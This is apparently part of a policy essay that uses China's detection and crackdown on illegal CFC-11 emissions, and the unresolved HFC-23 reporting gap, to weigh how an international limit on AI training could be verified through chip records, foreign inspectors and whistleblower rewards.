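In May 2018, scientists reported that atmospheric CFC-11 had fallen about half as fast since 2013 as it had between 2002 and 2012. They estimated new emissions at about 13,000 tonnes a year and suspected a source in East Asia (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*).

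Researchers then studied data from two monitoring stations downwind of China, on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations had recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and these spikes had grown since 2013. They used weather data and computer models to trace the air back to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as some of them describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The researchers would have missed the source if it had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south.

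The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, meanwhile investigated the factories, bought and tested chemicals, and accused 18 Chinese foam companies of using or selling CFC-11. It suspected that tighter rules on a replacement chemical had raised its price and led small manufacturers to return to CFC-11. Yang explains that regulators missed this because they closely watched about 50 chemical producers but not the many small foam companies, and had no equipment or procedures for detecting a gas they thought had been eliminated.

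At a treaty meeting in July 2018, the Chinese delegation praised the scientists' work but condemned the EIA's accusations as baseless. The environment ministry warned in a statement quoted by China Daily that any secret production would be "very difficult to find". By November, China had admitted to other governments that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

By then a national enforcement campaign had started. China described it in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), a submission that the United Nations Environment Programme circulated. Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. In the summer of 2019, the ministry sent officers to 11 provinces and cities, where they and local officials inspected another 656 companies.

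Inspectors also destroyed three secret CFC-11 factories, one of them behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province. To control the main ingredient, carbon tetrachloride, the ministry then stationed officials in two-week shifts at all 16 plants that produced it as a by-product. It also ordered the plants to install equipment that monitored their output continuously. Ten chemical companies offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity.

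The next table gives the results in thousands of tonnes a year. They come from *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), a summary by NOAA, the American government's atmospheric research agency.

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (eastern China) or 2014–2018 (global) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

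Emissions from eastern China fell by about two-thirds. According to NOAA's summary, global emissions in 2019 may still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than they should have been. The range is wide because old foam keeps leaking the gas, and scientists don't know exactly how fast the leaks should have declined.

China's enforcement campaign probably explains only part of the drop of 10,000 tonnes a year. Inspectors found only about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the secret factories. Other producers may have stopped because they feared an inspection, or the ministry may never have found the largest ones. Some producers may also have stopped before the scientists published anything. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) reports that emissions of two related chemicals fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which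 suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018. The air pollution inspections of 2017 covered some of the same areas and could have unintentionally scared these producers into stopping.

*Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 2024 measurements from three stations inside China and found that emissions of this related gas had fallen by 72% since 2016. China's own monitoring can therefore now support an independent estimate of whether a ban is working.

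The record on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is much worse. Countries that make a common refrigerant produce this gas as a by-product and must destroy it as far as practicable. China reported nationwide emissions of 900 tonnes in 2023, but measurements at the Jeju station pointed to about 5,600 tonnes from eastern China alone, according to Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*. That difference is about 40% of the worldwide gap between reported and measured emissions, and much of the rest could come from countries without suitable monitoring stations.

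The cause is still unknown. Plants may be destroying less of the gas than they report, or scientists may have missed a source. Reported and measured emissions agreed well until 2014, but a worldwide gap opened in 2015 and has persisted despite years of outside scrutiny. Before 2014, a United Nations carbon-credit scheme helped fund and verify the destruction of large amounts of HFC-23, mostly in China. Yang notes that the payments also encouraged some plants to produce extra gas in order to destroy it.

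### What could replace independence?

Foreign scientists could measure CFC-11 without China's permission and publish what they found. The central government then had a reason to act, and its inspectors had a specific chemical to look for and instruments that could find it. Independence can't explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions, because China's environment ministry was no more independent of the party than the CAC is.

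AI training is much harder to detect from abroad, because it doesn't release anything that a station in another country can measure. Satellites can see a large data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not what its chips are calculating. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk in favour of a treaty, acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify, particularly when inspectors have to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. Detection would also need to be faster. Scientists took about five years to expose the new CFC-11 emissions, while a developer can finish a large training run within months.

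Chips could supply some of the missing evidence. Keep the Future Human, which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, describes chips that would stop after a set amount of work unless someone renewed their permission. It also describes training procedures that produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing they used. A foreign inspector with that proof wouldn't have to trust the company or the CAC.

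The politics would be difficult, though, because the CAC has already objected to such features. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over the risk that the company's H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such backdoors. China would be more likely to accept a system that it had helped design and that also applied to American data centres.

Employees might be a cheaper source of information. China's chemical companies paid for tips about illegal gas, and a treaty could offer engineers much larger rewards for reporting a secret training run. It would also have to protect them, which would be hard to guarantee if they embarrassed a powerful company or revealed something the state considered secret.

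The central government's willingness to enforce is the part of the CFC-11 case least likely to apply to AI. Stopping a few small foam manufacturers cost China almost nothing, while continuing to deny the problem would have damaged its reputation. A limit on AI training would restrict some of China's most valued companies. China had also received the most money from the fund that helped developing countries give up ozone-destroying chemicals. Access to advanced chips might be a similar reward in an AI treaty, as long as China still needed them.

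Technical competence looks easier to achieve. By the autumn of 2019, just over a year after the first alarm, the environment ministry had given most provinces portable detectors, built six laboratories and trained 370 local officers. Counting the operations in a training run could also become fairly routine if chips kept reliable records. It would take much less expertise than judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But ControlAI's bans on dangerous abilities apply below the threshold too, so its regulator would need both skills.

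Good chip records and foreign inspectors could make up for much of the CAC's or MOST's lack of independence, because outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing when the regulator ignored a violation. They would work best when the violator was a company or a province. If the leadership broke the limit, they could only expose the violation, and other governments would have to decide how to respond.

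### Obstacles that any country would face

Several of these problems have little to do with China's political system. Every government would find it hard to distinguish training from other computing or to inspect a military project, and would worry that foreign inspectors might steal its companies' secrets. A fixed compute threshold would also become less effective in every country as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

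The United States would also struggle to provide the regulator that *A Narrow Path* calls for. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, out of public use. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that the government now runs what amounts to a licensing system for the most powerful models, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. This resembles the CAC's treatment of DiDi, when it acted first and supplied the legal basis later. The critic thought in 2025 that the United States and its leading laboratories might be a bigger obstacle to AI governance than China.

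But American journalists, courts, members of Congress and former employees can challenge a regulator that ignores a breach, though they sometimes fail. Their Chinese counterparts have much less freedom to do so, and it was foreign groups that exposed the CFC-11 violation in China. The same inspections would therefore probably reveal more in China, where fewer people can publish what the regulator has missed.
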